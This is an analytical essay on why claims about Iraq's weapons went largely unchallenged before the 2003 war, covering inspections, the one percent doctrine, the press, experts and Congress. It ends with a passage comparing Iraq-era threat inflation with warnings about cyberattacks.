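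However, the inspectors had overlooked Iraq's nuclear programme before they had the right to search the whole country, and by 1998 the IAEA had spent seven years finding and dismantling it. Past errors by experts are a reason to be less sure of any estimate, whether alarming or reassuring, but Rumsfeld used them only against the reassuring ones.

### How much an empty search should reassure

A search that finds no weapons is good evidence that there are none only if it would probably have found any that existed.

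Suppose someone starts out 70 percent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons and thinks a search would miss real weapons half the time. Out of 100 possible Iraqs, 70 would then be armed and 30 disarmed. A search would find nothing in all 30 disarmed ones and in 35 of the armed ones. So after an empty search, the chance that Iraq is armed falls to 35 out of 65, or about 54 percent.

If three more independent searches also find nothing, only about four of the 70 armed Iraqs remain undetected, alongside the 30 disarmed ones, so the chance that Iraq is armed falls to about 13 percent.

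Now suppose another person also starts at 70 percent but assumes that Iraqi concealment defeats 95 percent of searches. The first empty search barely changes this person's estimate.

| Assumed chance that a search misses real weapons | After one empty search | After four |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 54 percent | 13 percent |
| 95 percent | 69 percent | 66 percent |
| 100 percent | 70 percent | 70 percent |

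The second person would need about 54 empty searches to be as reassured as the first is after four. Both reason correctly from their assumptions. They agreed about the weapons at the outset and differ only about Iraq's skill at hiding them, which is a separate factual question that needs its own evidence. Someone who assumes that concealment always works has made the claim unfalsifiable.

Rumsfeld's suggestion fails by the same arithmetic. Searches of a disarmed Iraq would always come up empty, barring false alarms, so an empty search can't make weapons more likely. It looks like evidence of concealment only to someone already certain that Iraq is hiding weapons. A locked gate or a freshly scrubbed laboratory might be evidence of weapons, because it may be more common in an armed country than in a disarmed one.

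The example overstates how much the inspectors could learn, because it treats the four searches as independent. If Iraq had a source inside the inspection teams, for instance, it could have emptied every site in advance, and all the searches would have failed for the same reason. Suppose an armed Iraq had an even chance of having such a scheme. After four empty searches, the first person would still think it about 55 percent likely that Iraq was armed, and no number of further empty searches would bring that figure below about 54. Progress would require testing for the scheme itself, for example by checking whether Iraqis knew in advance where the inspectors were going.

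### What the inspectors established

The inspectors searched many sites in a short time. The IAEA had made 139 inspections at about 106 locations by 27 January 2003, according to a UN release reprinted in Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief Un Weapons Experts*. By 7 March it had made 218 at 141 sites, 21 of which it had never inspected before. Blix's UNMOVIC teams had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites by the end of February, according to another UN summary on Scoop. Forty-four of those sites were new, and the inspectors gave no notice of any visit.

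Blix told the Security Council on 7 March that his teams had far less difficulty getting prompt access than their predecessors did in the 1990s. According to CNN's transcript, he added that this "may well be due to the strong outside pressure". Supporters of the war could take this as proof that only the threat of force worked on Saddam, and opponents could reply that the threat was working.

Inspectors came close to settling whether Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme, because a thorough search was unlikely to miss large, fixed enrichment plants. In February, ElBaradei told the council that inspectors could judge whether a country had such a programme even without its full cooperation, as UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* reports. In March, he told it that industry at most of the sites had deteriorated substantially over the previous four years, because Iraq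 had lost foreign support and many skilled workers and had not maintained its sophisticated equipment.

This evidence was valuable whether or not inspectors could find a hidden plant, because even a perfectly concealed programme would have needed engineers and working machinery. Kaufmann thinks the inspections removed almost all remaining doubt about the nuclear claim, and on the evidence of March 2003 that seems right.

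The inspectors established less about chemical and biological weapons than about nuclear ones. They found no stocks, but stocks were far easier to hide than enrichment plants, and seven months later even Kay's much larger team had not yet examined most of Iraq's ammunition depots. Giving a single visit a one-in-two chance of finding real weapons may therefore be too optimistic.

But the inspectors could detect violations, and those they found concerned missiles. In January Blix reported that Iraq had rebuilt casting chambers that earlier inspectors had destroyed, and that these could make motors for missiles with ranges well beyond the permitted limit.

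The remaining case was mostly a problem of accounting, because Iraq could not show what had happened to all the munitions and agents it had once owned. A missing record of destruction is some evidence that the weapons survived, but it is weak evidence when the government kept poor records or was eager to destroy them. By March 2003 an open-minded official should have almost abandoned the nuclear claim, while still suspecting that Iraq might have some chemical shells.

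### Why Iraq could not clear itself

Iraq had disarmed, yet as it faced invasion it looked much like a country with something to hide. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains this by the choice Iraq's leaders faced from 1991 onwards. Both revealing more about their past weapons and continuing to deny them made the UN unlikely to lift sanctions.

In her lecture, Braut-Hegghammer traces how Iraq got into this position. The 1991 ceasefire terms required it to disarm completely and verifiably, but left the Security Council to decide whether sanctions would then end. Iraq's weapons scientists recommended declaring everything at once, but Hussein Kamel overruled them and chose to admit only what he thought foreigners already knew.

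Within weeks inspectors had photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away equipment that could only be used in a nuclear weapons programme. Iraq denied everything for a few days and then confessed. It still had thousands of undeclared chemical weapons and some biological ones. Its officials later explained that they destroyed these in secret because they feared an attack if they admitted to them as well. After that, Iraq could not honestly account for the missing weapons without admitting that it had lied.

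Iraq's attempts to escape suspicion usually made matters worse. When inspectors confronted it with evidence of biological weapons in 1995, Tariq Aziz wanted to admit the whole programme. Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden biological weapons inside its chemical declarations, so a full admission would reopen all of its accounts and prolong the sanctions. The government settled on a compromise that convinced nobody. It admitted making large amounts of biological agent but denied ever putting any into weapons.

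Kamel's defection soon afterwards pushed Iraq to hand over documents it had hidden, and sceptics on the Security Council cited them as proof that Iraq always had more to hide.

In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq's evasions almost certainly came more from a wish to keep its options open than from fear of exposing past misconduct. Braut-Hegghammer considers this judgement sensible at the time, but found that nobody seriously revisited it as Iraq's cooperation improved. In 1992 UN inspectors privately told Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was accounting.

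The pattern continued until the invasion. Early in 2002 Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to rebut the American claims. They decided against it. The reasons in their correspondence included protecting former suppliers and keeping missile details secret, but not that Iraq still had an active programme. In its declaration to the UN that December, Iraq left out some information it had previously disclosed, because it feared that any equipment with a possible military use would serve as a pretext for war. Critics then accused Iraq of not being open.

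Iraqi officials ordered their staff never to mention nerve gas in communications. Iraq had no nerve gas, and the order was meant to avoid trouble, but foreigners read it as an attempt to remove evidence. Powell played the Security Council an intercepted conversation about such an order.

Saddam could not rely on his own people either. Braut-Hegghammer found that senior officials sometimes pleaded with subordinates for hours to cooperate with the inspectors, and that some staff kept weapons documents at home, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Some senior officials did not believe Saddam when he told them the weapons were gone.

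Much of this evidence comes from internal Iraqi papers not meant for foreign readers, which makes it more credible than what Iraqis told inspectors. Saddam may have been bluffing to frighten Iran, as is commonly argued, but the records she describes show that officials mainly worried about the consequences of confessing. Iraq still largely created this dilemma itself, because following its scientists' advice in 1991 would have avoided it. Her account explains Baghdad's behaviour better than Washington's, since a government can misread its opponent honestly or because it prefers the alarming interpretation.

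Even a disarmed Iraq had reasons to conceal documents and clean up sites, so its evasive behaviour was much weaker evidence of hidden weapons than it appeared to be.

### The one percent doctrine

Even if every search had counted fully, some officials held a standard that searches could not have met. The journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* describes how Cheney learned in November 2001 of contacts between Pakistani nuclear scientists and al-Qaeda. In Suskind's account, Cheney responded that if there was even a one percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty when deciding what to do.

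People often repeat Cheney's remark as though it had been about Iraq. A book review published by AFSA, the association of American diplomats, has him saying that a one percent chance of Saddam having such weapons would justify an invasion. The reviewer objects that nobody is ever more than 99 percent certain about a foreign leader's intentions, so the rule would make war inevitable. Although the remark wasn't about Iraq, the objection still applies to anyone who used the rule there.

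With the made-up numbers above, someone who thinks a search misses half the time would need eight independent empty searches before their estimated probability that the weapons exist fell below one percent, while someone who thinks concealment defeats 95 percent of searches would need 107.

The doctrine contains the sound idea that a small chance of something terrible can deserve more attention than a large chance of something minor. If an attack that would kill a million people has a one percent chance of happening, its expected toll, the number of deaths multiplied by the probability, is 10,000. A government could reasonably go to great lengths to remove such a risk.

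The mistake is to treat a one percent chance as a certainty. A government that did so would accept a war that killed nearly a million people to prevent an expected loss of 10,000 lives. It would also stop caring about intelligence, because it would respond the same way whether the chance of danger was one percent or ninety.

### Precaution against only one kind of risk

The doctrine also fails because wars carry small chances of catastrophe too. If there is a one percent chance that an invasion will scatter a dictator's weapons among terrorists, a government that treats every such chance as certain must invade to prevent one catastrophe and not invade to prevent another.

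In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy and holds that governments should act against serious dangers without waiting for full proof. He argued that in its strong form the principle gives no guidance, because most decisions carry risks on every side, including the decision to take precautions. It appears to give an answer only when people ignore some of those risks. He counted Bush's defence of the Iraq war as an example of precautionary reasoning.

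Jessica Stern, a scholar of terrorism, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor, examined the war in more detail in *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006). They pointed out that an administration sceptical of the precautionary principle in environmental policy had adopted it for national security. They did not oppose precaution itself, but wanted governments to assess counterterrorism measures as regulators assess environmental rules, by weighing the dangers a measure would reduce against those it would create.

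Near the end of his UN speech, Bush described two possible futures. If the world failed to act, Iraqis would remain oppressed, Saddam would dominate his neighbours, and he might arm terrorists for attacks far worse than September 11. If it acted, Iraq could become a democracy and inspire reform across the Muslim world. Bush said that neither outcome was certain, but he mentioned nothing that might go wrong after an invasion.

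The risks of war were known. Freedman quotes a 1996 interview in which Cheney explained why American troops had not overthrown Saddam in 1991. Cheney said it would have needed a very large force for a long time, and the United States would have had to take responsibility for what happened in Iraq afterwards. He also worried that the country might break apart. The qualification that officials cut from the British dossier had pointed to another risk, that an attack might lead Saddam to use his weapons.

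Kaufmann notes that the administration promised a short, cheap occupation and a friendly democracy, and that hardly anyone challenged this before the war. He therefore declines to guess whether a proper debate about the war's expense and harm would have changed public opinion. By the summer of 2004, he could already list armed resistance, damage to America's reputation and growing support for views like al-Qaeda's.

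Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro give a more careful defence of preventive war than the one percent doctrine. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, they argue that the United States invaded mainly to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, which would have quickly and greatly shifted the balance of power. They think a government can rationally go to war over a suspicion if it cannot find out the truth in time. A reply on the same blog objects that imperfect information cannot explain the war, because Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations shortly before it began and the administration ignored them.

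The inspections raise the same difficulty for Debs and Monteiro. Their argument requires that the United States could not learn the truth, but by March 2003 inspectors were getting closer to it on nuclear weapons, the ones that matter to their argument. Bush had argued at the UN that each step Iraq took towards the worst weapons would narrow America's options. This was a good reason not to wait indefinitely for proof about a nuclear programme, but the inspectors were looking for one and finding decaying factories. Officials believed that Iraq had held chemical and biological weapons for years, so waiting a few more months would have added little to the danger.

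Waiting had a drawback, because the army that kept up the pressure on Iraq could not stay in the Gulf indefinitely. But keeping it there for another season would have cost far less than occupying Iraq.

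## Why did the press, independent experts and Congress not stop the claims?

By March 2003 most of the case against the administration's claims was public. ElBaradei had reported to the Security Council in open session, Senator Graham had read out the CIA's doubts that Saddam would attack, and a few reporters had described the disputes among analysts. But voters would have had to put this evidence together themselves. The marketplace of ideas depends on the press, independent experts and the opposition party to do that work, and Kaufmann's fourth cause is their weakness.

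The press, independent experts and Congress also relied on one another, so a failure in one weakened the others. Reporters had few prominent opponents of the war to build stories around, because the Democrats did not organise opposition. Experts needed reporters to publicise their objections, and politicians found it easier to object when reporters had already given the public reasons for doubt.

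### Why the news followed officials

In 1990 the political scientist W. Lance Bennett used the term "indexing" to describe how American journalists tend to match the range of views in their stories to the range of views among powerful officials. If the president and the leaders of Congress disagree about a tax bill, for example, reporters quote both sides and look for weaknesses in each. But coverage narrows when they agree or one side keeps quiet, whatever people outside government think.

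Bennett, Lawrence and Livingston applied this idea to Iraq in *When the Press Fails* (2007). They argue that the American press does well when the government is already weighing competing proposals, but badly when officials leave a doubtful policy unchallenged, which is when the public most needs an independent press. This happens without anyone having to order it, because officials' briefings, hearings and votes each give reporters something new to write. A professor or a retired diplomat can raise an objection, but repeating it the next day isn't news.

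Their main example is the first weekend of the administration's television campaign. On 8 September 2002, the *New York Times* led with a story about the aluminium tubes and reported officials' argument that the first sign of a "smoking gun" might be a mushroom cloud. Rice used the same image on CNN that day, and Cheney cited the article on NBC. To viewers, the newspaper seemed to confirm the government's claims, but it had got the story from the government.

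The *Times* report on those interviews noted that the officials had used almost identical language, and described this as a sign of a coordinated campaign to win over Congress and the UN. It did not examine whether the claims were true. Bennett and his colleagues think this was typical. Reporters treated the selling of the war as a story about power and asked whether anyone could stop the president. Foreign governments and the UN apparently could not, so their objections carried less weight in the coverage.

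The habit continued after the invasion. In spring 2005 a London newspaper published the minutes of a secret prewar British meeting, at which an intelligence official just back from Washington had reported that the "facts were being fixed around the policy." American news organisations mostly treated the minutes as old news or as a problem for Blair's election campaign. When a Democratic congressman held an informal hearing on them, a *Washington Post* reporter mocked it as a trip to "the land of make-believe", because the Democrats lacked the power in the House to act on what they heard.

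The book covers selected episodes, and a critic could choose others. Studies that count every story over a period can better show how common the pattern was.

### What the networks broadcast

The count Kaufmann relies on comes from Fairness & Accuracy In Reporting, a progressive advocacy group. Its report, *In Iraq Crisis, Networks Are Megaphones for Official Views*, covers everyone quoted about Iraq on the nightly news programmes of ABC, CBS, NBC and PBS between 30 January and 12 February 2003. More than half of the 393 sources were American officials. Seventeen percent were sceptical of the administration's policy, most of them Iraqi or other foreign officials. Only 4 percent, about 16 people, were sceptical Americans, and half of these were people reporters had stopped in the street. The share of sceptics ranged from 14 percent on NBC to 21 percent on PBS.

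The group ended its report by urging readers to press the networks for a wider range of sources, so it had a stake in the result. The short period is a bigger problem, because Powell addressed the Security Council in the middle of those two weeks and almost any count of sources would have found a great many American officials.

The political scientists Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino avoided this problem by covering the whole campaign. For *Whose Views Made the News?* (2010), they analysed all 1,434 evening news stories about Iraq on ABC, CBS and NBC from 1 August 2002 to 19 March 2003. Bush administration officials were again the most quoted sources, and the coverage as a whole favoured war. But the networks also regularly reported opposition from abroad.

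Good Authority's *Was There Bias in Media Coverage of the March to War* (2008) summarised an earlier version of the study, which covered 908 stories on ABC and CBS. Of the quotations in those stories, 34 percent supported the administration, 35 percent were neutral and 30 percent opposed it. Hayes and Guardino concluded that the figures flatly contradicted the charge that the networks had shut out dissent.

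Much of that dissent came from people Americans had little reason to trust. Forty percent of the antiwar quotations came from Saddam Hussein and his officials, 17 percent from other foreign sources such as French leaders, and 8 percent from UN officials. CBS News' *Selling The War, Part CCXVI*, a commentary on the study, concludes that nearly all the opposition came from foreigners. These figures add up to only about two-thirds, so other sources voiced more of the opposition than the commentary suggests, though Democrats and antiwar groups were still barely heard.

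FAIR's 17 percent is a share of people and this study's 30 percent is a share of quotations, and they cover different periods and networks, so they do not really conflict. Both counts show that television viewers heard very little criticism from prominent Americans. The larger study is better evidence for this. It also shows that when American officials did not supply an opposing view, the networks looked for foreign officials who would, so indexing needs a qualification.

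Hayes and Guardino at first assumed that viewers would discount arguments from Saddam. They later found signs that some viewers had listened to other foreigners. Many ordinary Democrats opposed the war, even though almost no leading Democrats were telling them to. Hayes and Guardino (2011), in *The Influence of Foreign Voices on U.S. Public Opinion*, combined their analysis of the news with opinion surveys and argued that foreign leaders had persuaded some Democrats and independents to oppose the war. Feldman, Huddy and Marcus attribute the same change to newspapers. Both explanations could be true, since newspapers also reported what the French and the UN were saying, but this overlap makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

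### The *Times* and Knight Ridder

In May 2004 the editors of the *New York Times* wrote that some of their coverage had not been as rigorous as it should have been. Several flawed articles had relied on Iraqi defectors and exiles who wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam, and American officials who favoured intervention had often been eager to confirm what the exiles said. The editors did not single out any reporter, but thought that editors at several levels had perhaps been too intent on publishing scoops.

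Their account of the tubes shows how a newspaper can print the truth without most readers noticing it. The *Times* article of 8 September was 3,600 words long, and the first hints that the tubes might not be for centrifuges came 1,700 words in. Five days later the paper's reporters learned that the agencies disagreed, but the paper reported this deep in an article on page A13, under a headline about the steps Iraq was taking to build banned weapons. When the IAEA challenged the evidence in January, the paper ran the story on page A10. Its editors put officials' claims on the front page and the doubts inside.

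Reporters at Knight Ridder, a chain that owned about thirty newspapers, had taken a different approach. On 9 October 2002, the day before the House voted on the war, Warren Strobel and Jonathan Landay of its Washington bureau and their editor, John Walcott, reported that intelligence analysts felt strong pressure from the Pentagon to "cook the intelligence books", in the words of one official. According to Kaufmann, a dozen others they interviewed agreed and none disagreed.

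The *Times* and Knight Ridder reported differently mostly because they called different people. The *Times* had good access to senior officials, while Knight Ridder's reporters relied more on lower-ranking people who handled the evidence. Their work shows that reporters could find plenty of dissent inside the government without an opposition party. But such stories could do little alone. Knight Ridder owned no newspaper in Washington or New York, where politicians and other journalists would have read it, and most of the national press did not follow up its reporting.

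The Knight Ridder story was also open to dispute. The two official inquiries later found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgements. But the reporters established that people close to the evidence were unhappy with how officials were using it, which was reason enough for other reporters to investigate.

Kaufmann suggests several further reasons for the press's caution. Reporters may have feared losing access to officials, although he admits the effect on what they published is uncertain. News organisations may have thought Americans did not want criticism of national policy, and during the war CNN broadcast a cheerleading version for American viewers and a more balanced one for the rest of the world. Conservative talk shows and Fox also ensured that any official claim found support somewhere, which made the news as a whole look like an exchange of partisan opinions.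 This last reason can't explain why the *Times*, which was not a conservative outlet, got the tubes wrong.

### Experts against the president

Kaufmann's third cause is the White House's advantage in authority on national security, which makes the public more likely to believe it than a critic with better evidence. On domestic policy, a president has rivals of similar standing, such as Congress, the courts, unions and churches, but on national security there is usually nobody comparable. In a December 2002 Gallup poll, 52 percent of Americans said they would trust the administration over the international inspectors, and 36 percent said they would trust the inspectors.

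The advantage also lets officials set the agenda. Critics had to answer the administration point by point and had few chances to present their own account of Iraq as a whole. A president's team can keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it. In January 2004, when the Iraq Survey Group had still found no weapons, Cheney told National Public Radio that there was "overwhelming evidence" of a connection between al-Qaeda and the Iraqi government.

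Officials used the same authority against the experts who contradicted them. On 16 March 2003, days before the invasion, Cheney told an interviewer that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong" and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam was doing. Kaufmann replies that the agency's record on Iraq since the 1980s was better than that of its more alarmist critics. That defence fits the years after 1991, but the agency had missed Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War. Cheney used that failure to dismiss inspectors who by 2003 had far greater powers. Public belief that Iraq had a nuclear programme fell only slightly while those inspectors were at work.

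Kenneth Pollack, who was not part of the administration, probably did more than any other expert to help it. He had worked on Iraq at the CIA and then on President Clinton's National Security Council, so Democrats could not dismiss him as one of Bush's hawks. He seemed to have changed his mind about containment because of evidence, and his argument about the danger to Iraq's neighbours did not depend on the claims about September 11 that many liberals disbelieved. Chris Suellentrop wrote in *Slate* that Pollack's book, *The Threatening Storm*, had turned more doves into hawks than Bush and two of the war's best-known advocates combined.

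Many readers overlooked Pollack's advice in the book that the United States should deal with al-Qaeda first and prepare for a long and expensive reconstruction. The administration was promising a quick war and a cheap occupation, but it could still use his conclusion that Saddam had to go. Pollack later became a critic, and in 2003 he told the journalist Seymour Hersh that Bush's officials had dismantled the filtering process that had kept bad information from policymakers for fifty years.

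Experts who opposed the war had a harder time getting attention. On 26 September 2002 the *New York Times* published an opinion article by Pollack, "Why Iraq Can't Be Deterred". In the same day's paper, 33 scholars of international relations had to buy an advertisement to argue that war with Iraq was not in America's national interest. Many of them were realists, who think that states mainly respond to power and that threats of retaliation usually work, even against brutal rulers. They argued that Saddam could not use a nuclear weapon without suffering massive retaliation and that nobody had produced credible evidence that he was working with al-Qaeda. The signatories included John Mearsheimer, Stephen Walt and Kenneth Waltz, as well as Kaufmann, Snyder and Van Evera, so some of the main theorists of the marketplace of ideas were among the experts ignored in it.

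Kaufmann thinks experts failed partly because they seemed to cancel one another out. Conservative think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute could answer any critic with an expert who looked equally qualified. Most people can't judge an expert's credentials or independence, so hearing a well-supported objection and a weak rebuttal left their views roughly unchanged.

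In a chapter published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, Benjamin Friedman doubts that defence analysts are as independent as they look. People who choose to study weapons tend to believe in using them. Some analysts do paid work for defence contractors or depend on Pentagon contracts, and many hope for jobs in a future administration. Friedman thinks they concentrate on how to fight a threat because asking whether it is serious could harm their careers, though he does not accuse them of lying. University researchers face less of this pressure, and they made up most of the advertisement's signatories.

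Paying more attention to critics would have helped most with the claims about deterrence and the aluminum tubes. Many critics themselves suspected that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so they could only have told the public that this claim was a guess.

### What Congress asked and read

Congress could call witnesses and read the secret estimate, which reporters and professors could not do. Democrats controlled the Senate in the autumn of 2002, so they chaired its committees and scheduled its votes. Bennett and colleagues were asked why the press should have had to challenge the administration when other institutions did not, and they could fairly have pointed to this record. Their *Response to Ellen Mickiewicz's review of When the Press Fails* (2009) describes the responsibility of government institutions as an excellent question that might fill a book.

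Kaufmann examined the hearings on Iraq held between July and October 2002. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended, and he reports that none of them questioned the administration's claims about Saddam's intentions or the nuclear threat.

His list leaves out a closed session of the Senate Intelligence Committee on 2 October. Levin asked whether Saddam was likely to start an attack with weapons of mass destruction if he did not feel threatened, and a senior intelligence official answered that the likelihood was low for the foreseeable future. The public learned of this exchange when Graham read out Tenet's letter. This one question produced some of the most useful evidence in the debate, which makes the silence in the other hearings harder to excuse.

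In 2004 the *Washington Post*, citing congressional aides who looked after the secret copies, reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary of the intelligence estimate. The dissents on the aluminum tubes were in the full text.

Congress had little time for reading because congressional elections were due on 5 November. Paul Pillar, in The National Interest's *Democrats and the Iraq War*, recalls that Democrats wanted the vote on Iraq to take place as long before the elections as possible. Congress therefore held no committee hearings on the war resolution itself, and the agencies had to write the estimate in a hurry.

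Levin proposed an alternative that would have authorised force only if Iraq failed to comply with a new UN resolution on inspections. The Senate defeated it by 75 votes to 24, a margin similar to the one by which it passed the war resolution. Lincoln Chafee, the only Republican senator to vote against the war, later said that most of his colleagues had been "immune to persuasion".

The vote was less one-sided than the silence in the hearings suggests. Bennett and colleagues write that most Democrats voted for the invasion, but this is true only of the Senate, where Democrats backed the resolution by 29 to 21. House Democrats opposed it by 126 to 81, which made the total across both chambers 147 against and 110 in favour. But reporters quote party leaders, and the Democratic leaders in the Senate and House, Tom Daschle and Richard Gephardt, both voted for the resolution.

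On 12 February 2003, Senator Robert Byrd gave a speech against the war, complaining that the Senate was "silent" on the eve of a conflict that could kill many Iraqis. The political scientist John Huber writes in *Sleepwalking Democrats and American Public Support for President Bush's Attack on Iraq* (2003) that the media virtually ignored Byrd because no other Democratic senators took up his arguments.

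### Why was the opposition so weak?

Kaufmann argues that the new question about an attack on the United States split the Democrats, and those who still trusted containment could not oppose the war without dividing the party. Presidential hopefuls feared looking weak and preferred to criticise Bush for not being tough enough. Four of the six members of Congress who ran for the Democratic nomination in 2004 had voted for the war.

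Ronald Krebs thinks that this gives the administration too much credit. In *Selling the Market Short?* (2005), an exchange between Krebs and Kaufmann, he offered a competing explanation. According to Krebs, Democrats held their tongues mainly because September 11 had left them without an argument that they could defend in public, and the president's special authority had little to do with it. A vivid recent attack made people ask whether another was possible, when they would normally have asked how likely it was. As quoted in the Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005), Krebs went through the replies that Democrats might have made:

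- *Saddam was a minor figure.* Both parties had called him a serious threat for years.
- *He could be deterred.* Pollack's testimony and the supposed link with al-Qaeda undercut this.
- *He probably wasn't building nuclear weapons.* The possibility that he was now counted for more than the probability that he wasn't.
- *Al-Qaeda and the nuclear material in the former Soviet Union should come first.* Officials were forecasting an easy war, so the country could apparently do everything at once.

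Krebs calls it "rhetorical coercion" when opponents give in without being persuaded, because they expect any reply to fail. In a 2007 article, "Fixing the Meaning of 9/11", he and Jennifer Lobasz argued that leading Democrats had accepted Bush's description of the attacks as the opening of a war on terror, and so found it hard to object when he extended that war to Iraq.

Daniel Nexon, a friend of Krebs who discussed his argument on the blog, found it largely convincing but saw a risk of circularity, because the opposition's failure can be mistaken for evidence that it had to fail. Nexon suspected that less technical appeals, aimed at people's emotions as the administration's were, might have worked better. Krebs's explanation also fits the party's leaders better than the party as a whole. The 147 Democrats who voted against the war evidently thought they could justify their votes to their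 constituents, and one of them, Paul Wellstone of Minnesota, was in the middle of a close race for re-election.

In *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), Jane Cramer argues that the main explanation is pressure to be patriotic, rather than presidential power or public fear. In her account, this pressure silenced the Democrats early in 2002 and then defeated them in the struggle over the war resolution. She traces it to two expectations that took hold during the Cold War, that politicians should not argue about national security and that Congress should defer to the president on war. She distinguishes this from ordinary patriotism because it stops a democracy from debating. The House majority leader, Tom DeLay, gave the kind of response she has in mind, though long after the vote. When Senator Edward Kennedy charged in 2004 that the administration had put a "spin" on the intelligence, DeLay replied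 that Kennedy had "insulted the president's patriotism."

In The National Interest, John Schuessler suspects that most Democrats in Congress knew Bush was inflating the threat. But he says they expected a short war and a decisive victory, and remembered that most of them had opposed the Gulf War, which proved successful and popular. Bush's decision to go to the UN then let them vote for force while claiming to support diplomacy. Pillar agrees about the Gulf War but thinks Bush went to the UN mainly to satisfy the British and Powell. Either way, the decision gave Democrats an excuse. Schuessler offers no direct evidence of what they privately believed.

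Friedman's chapter, which covers American threat inflation in general, starts from the observation that small groups with a lot at stake organise, while large groups with little at stake do not. An expansive foreign policy brings large benefits to military services, contractors and the districts that host them. Taxpayers each bear a small part of the cost, and since the draft ended only volunteers have done the fighting. For most people, checking a claim about a foreign weapons programme takes more effort than it is worth. Members of Congress often join the defence committees to protect a local base or factory, and they rarely question the threats that justify one another's projects.

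Competing groups may correct one another's exaggerations without the public finding out. The Air Force corrected the estimate's claim about Iraqi drones, but the administration kept the objection secret. Friedman's theory also does not easily explain the timing, because costs and benefits were distributed in much the same way in 1998, when the hawks' letter to Clinton had almost no effect.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

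Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about who should have opposed the war and when.

| Explanation | What should be true if it was the main cause |
|---|---|
| Split party | Democrats who voted for war feared an Iraqi attack in private as well as in public. |
| No acceptable reply | Many Democrats who voted for war had private doubts, and dropped arguments that they had tried. |
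| Militarised patriotism | Democrats were also quiet about earlier wars, and members with distinguished war records spoke more freely. |
| Expected quick victory | Members who expected a long occupation mostly voted no. |
| Concentrated benefits | Votes followed defence jobs, and opposition was weak whenever few voters bore the costs. |

The Gulf War is a partial test of these explanations. In January 1991, 45 Democratic senators voted against authorising force and only ten voted for it. The United States already had a volunteer army, the president had the same authority in foreign policy, and the Cold War had barely ended. Patriotic pressure and widely spread costs therefore cannot alone explain why so many Democrats voted for force in 2002. By then, September 11 had happened, there was a new question about attacks on the United states, and Democrats remembered having opposed a popular war.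 These changes fit the explanations of Krebs, Kaufmann and Schuessler respectively, but comparing the two votes cannot separate their effects.

Britain, Australia and Spain had debates that the United States did not. Their governments all supported Bush, but Huber found lively opposition from party leaders or rebels in these countries. Three British ministers resigned, including Cook, and the Australian Senate censured the prime minister. In November 2002, 47 percent of the British and 62 percent of Americans favoured military action, although the pollsters worded the question differently in each country. Huber attributes the gap mainly to the Democrats' silence.

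Huber doubts that fear of terrorism explains American support for the war, because 65 percent of the French called terrorism a very big problem in their country, compared with 50 percent of Americans, and the French mostly opposed the war. This supports Cramer's view that fear was not decisive. It is weaker evidence against Krebs, whose argument is about what American politicians could acceptably say after an attack on their own country. Huber also can't show that party leaders created public opinion abroad, since Spanish or British politicians may have opposed the war because their voters already did. The Spanish and British governments backed the invasion despite this opposition, so a vigorous debate might have changed American opinion without preventing the war.

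Most House Democrats voted against the war and most Senate Democrats voted for it, which suggests electoral calculation. Senators face whole states and are more likely to want to be president, while representatives answer to smaller and often safer districts. Senators would therefore have had more reason to worry about opposing a war that ended in a popular victory. Fear of seeming unpatriotic would produce the same pattern, however, so to separate the two explanations researchers would need to compare members with similar seats who expected different kinds of war.

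The growth of opposition after 2003 does not help decide between the explanations either. Kaufmann observes that strong opposition usually appears only after failures that bring heavy losses, as it did over Vietnam. Schuessler would expect opposition to grow because the quick victory never came, and Krebs because the shock of September 11 was fading.

The best evidence would be what Democrats wrote and told their staff before the vote, such as letters, speech drafts and notes of private briefings. Kaufmann's account would gain support if they privately feared an Iraqi attack, and Schuessler's or Krebs's if they privately disbelieved the claims. Discarded speech drafts might show which of the latter two was right. Memoirs are less useful, because a senator who voted for a failed war would rather remember being deceived by the president than expecting an easy victory.

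## Which AI threat claims rest on evidence that outsiders cannot check?

In 2002 Americans had to judge the claims about Iraq largely from the intelligence the White House chose to release. A few years later, officials likewise warned of devastating cyberattacks while keeping most of their evidence secret. Those warnings are now old enough to compare with what happened, which makes them a useful guide to current claims about AI.

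### The Iraq comparison in cybersecurity

*Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) argued that Washington was inflating the threat of cyberattacks much as it had inflated the threat from Iraq. Both authors worked at the Mercatus Center, a George Mason University research centre that is generally sceptical of regulation, and they objected to proposals to regulate internet companies.

Brito and Watkins criticized, among others, a 2008 report by a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The commission wrote that the United States was losing a battle "fought mainly in the shadows", and that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins replied that probing a network is like trying a doorknob, so the count doesn't show how many people got in. The commission had received classified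 briefings, and Brito and Watkins suspected that its stronger claims came from those.

Their other main target was *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by Richard Clarke, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, and Robert Knake. Clarke and Knake described an attack that would blow up refineries, derail trains, black out the country and kill several thousand Americans, and claimed that a hostile state could do all this in fifteen minutes. Their public evidence was mostly denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with so many requests that it stops responding. They admitted these attacks were primitive, but said that "attackers did not want to reveal their more sophisticated capabilities, yet." Officials had reasoned the same way about Iraq when they treated empty searches as a sign of good concealment.

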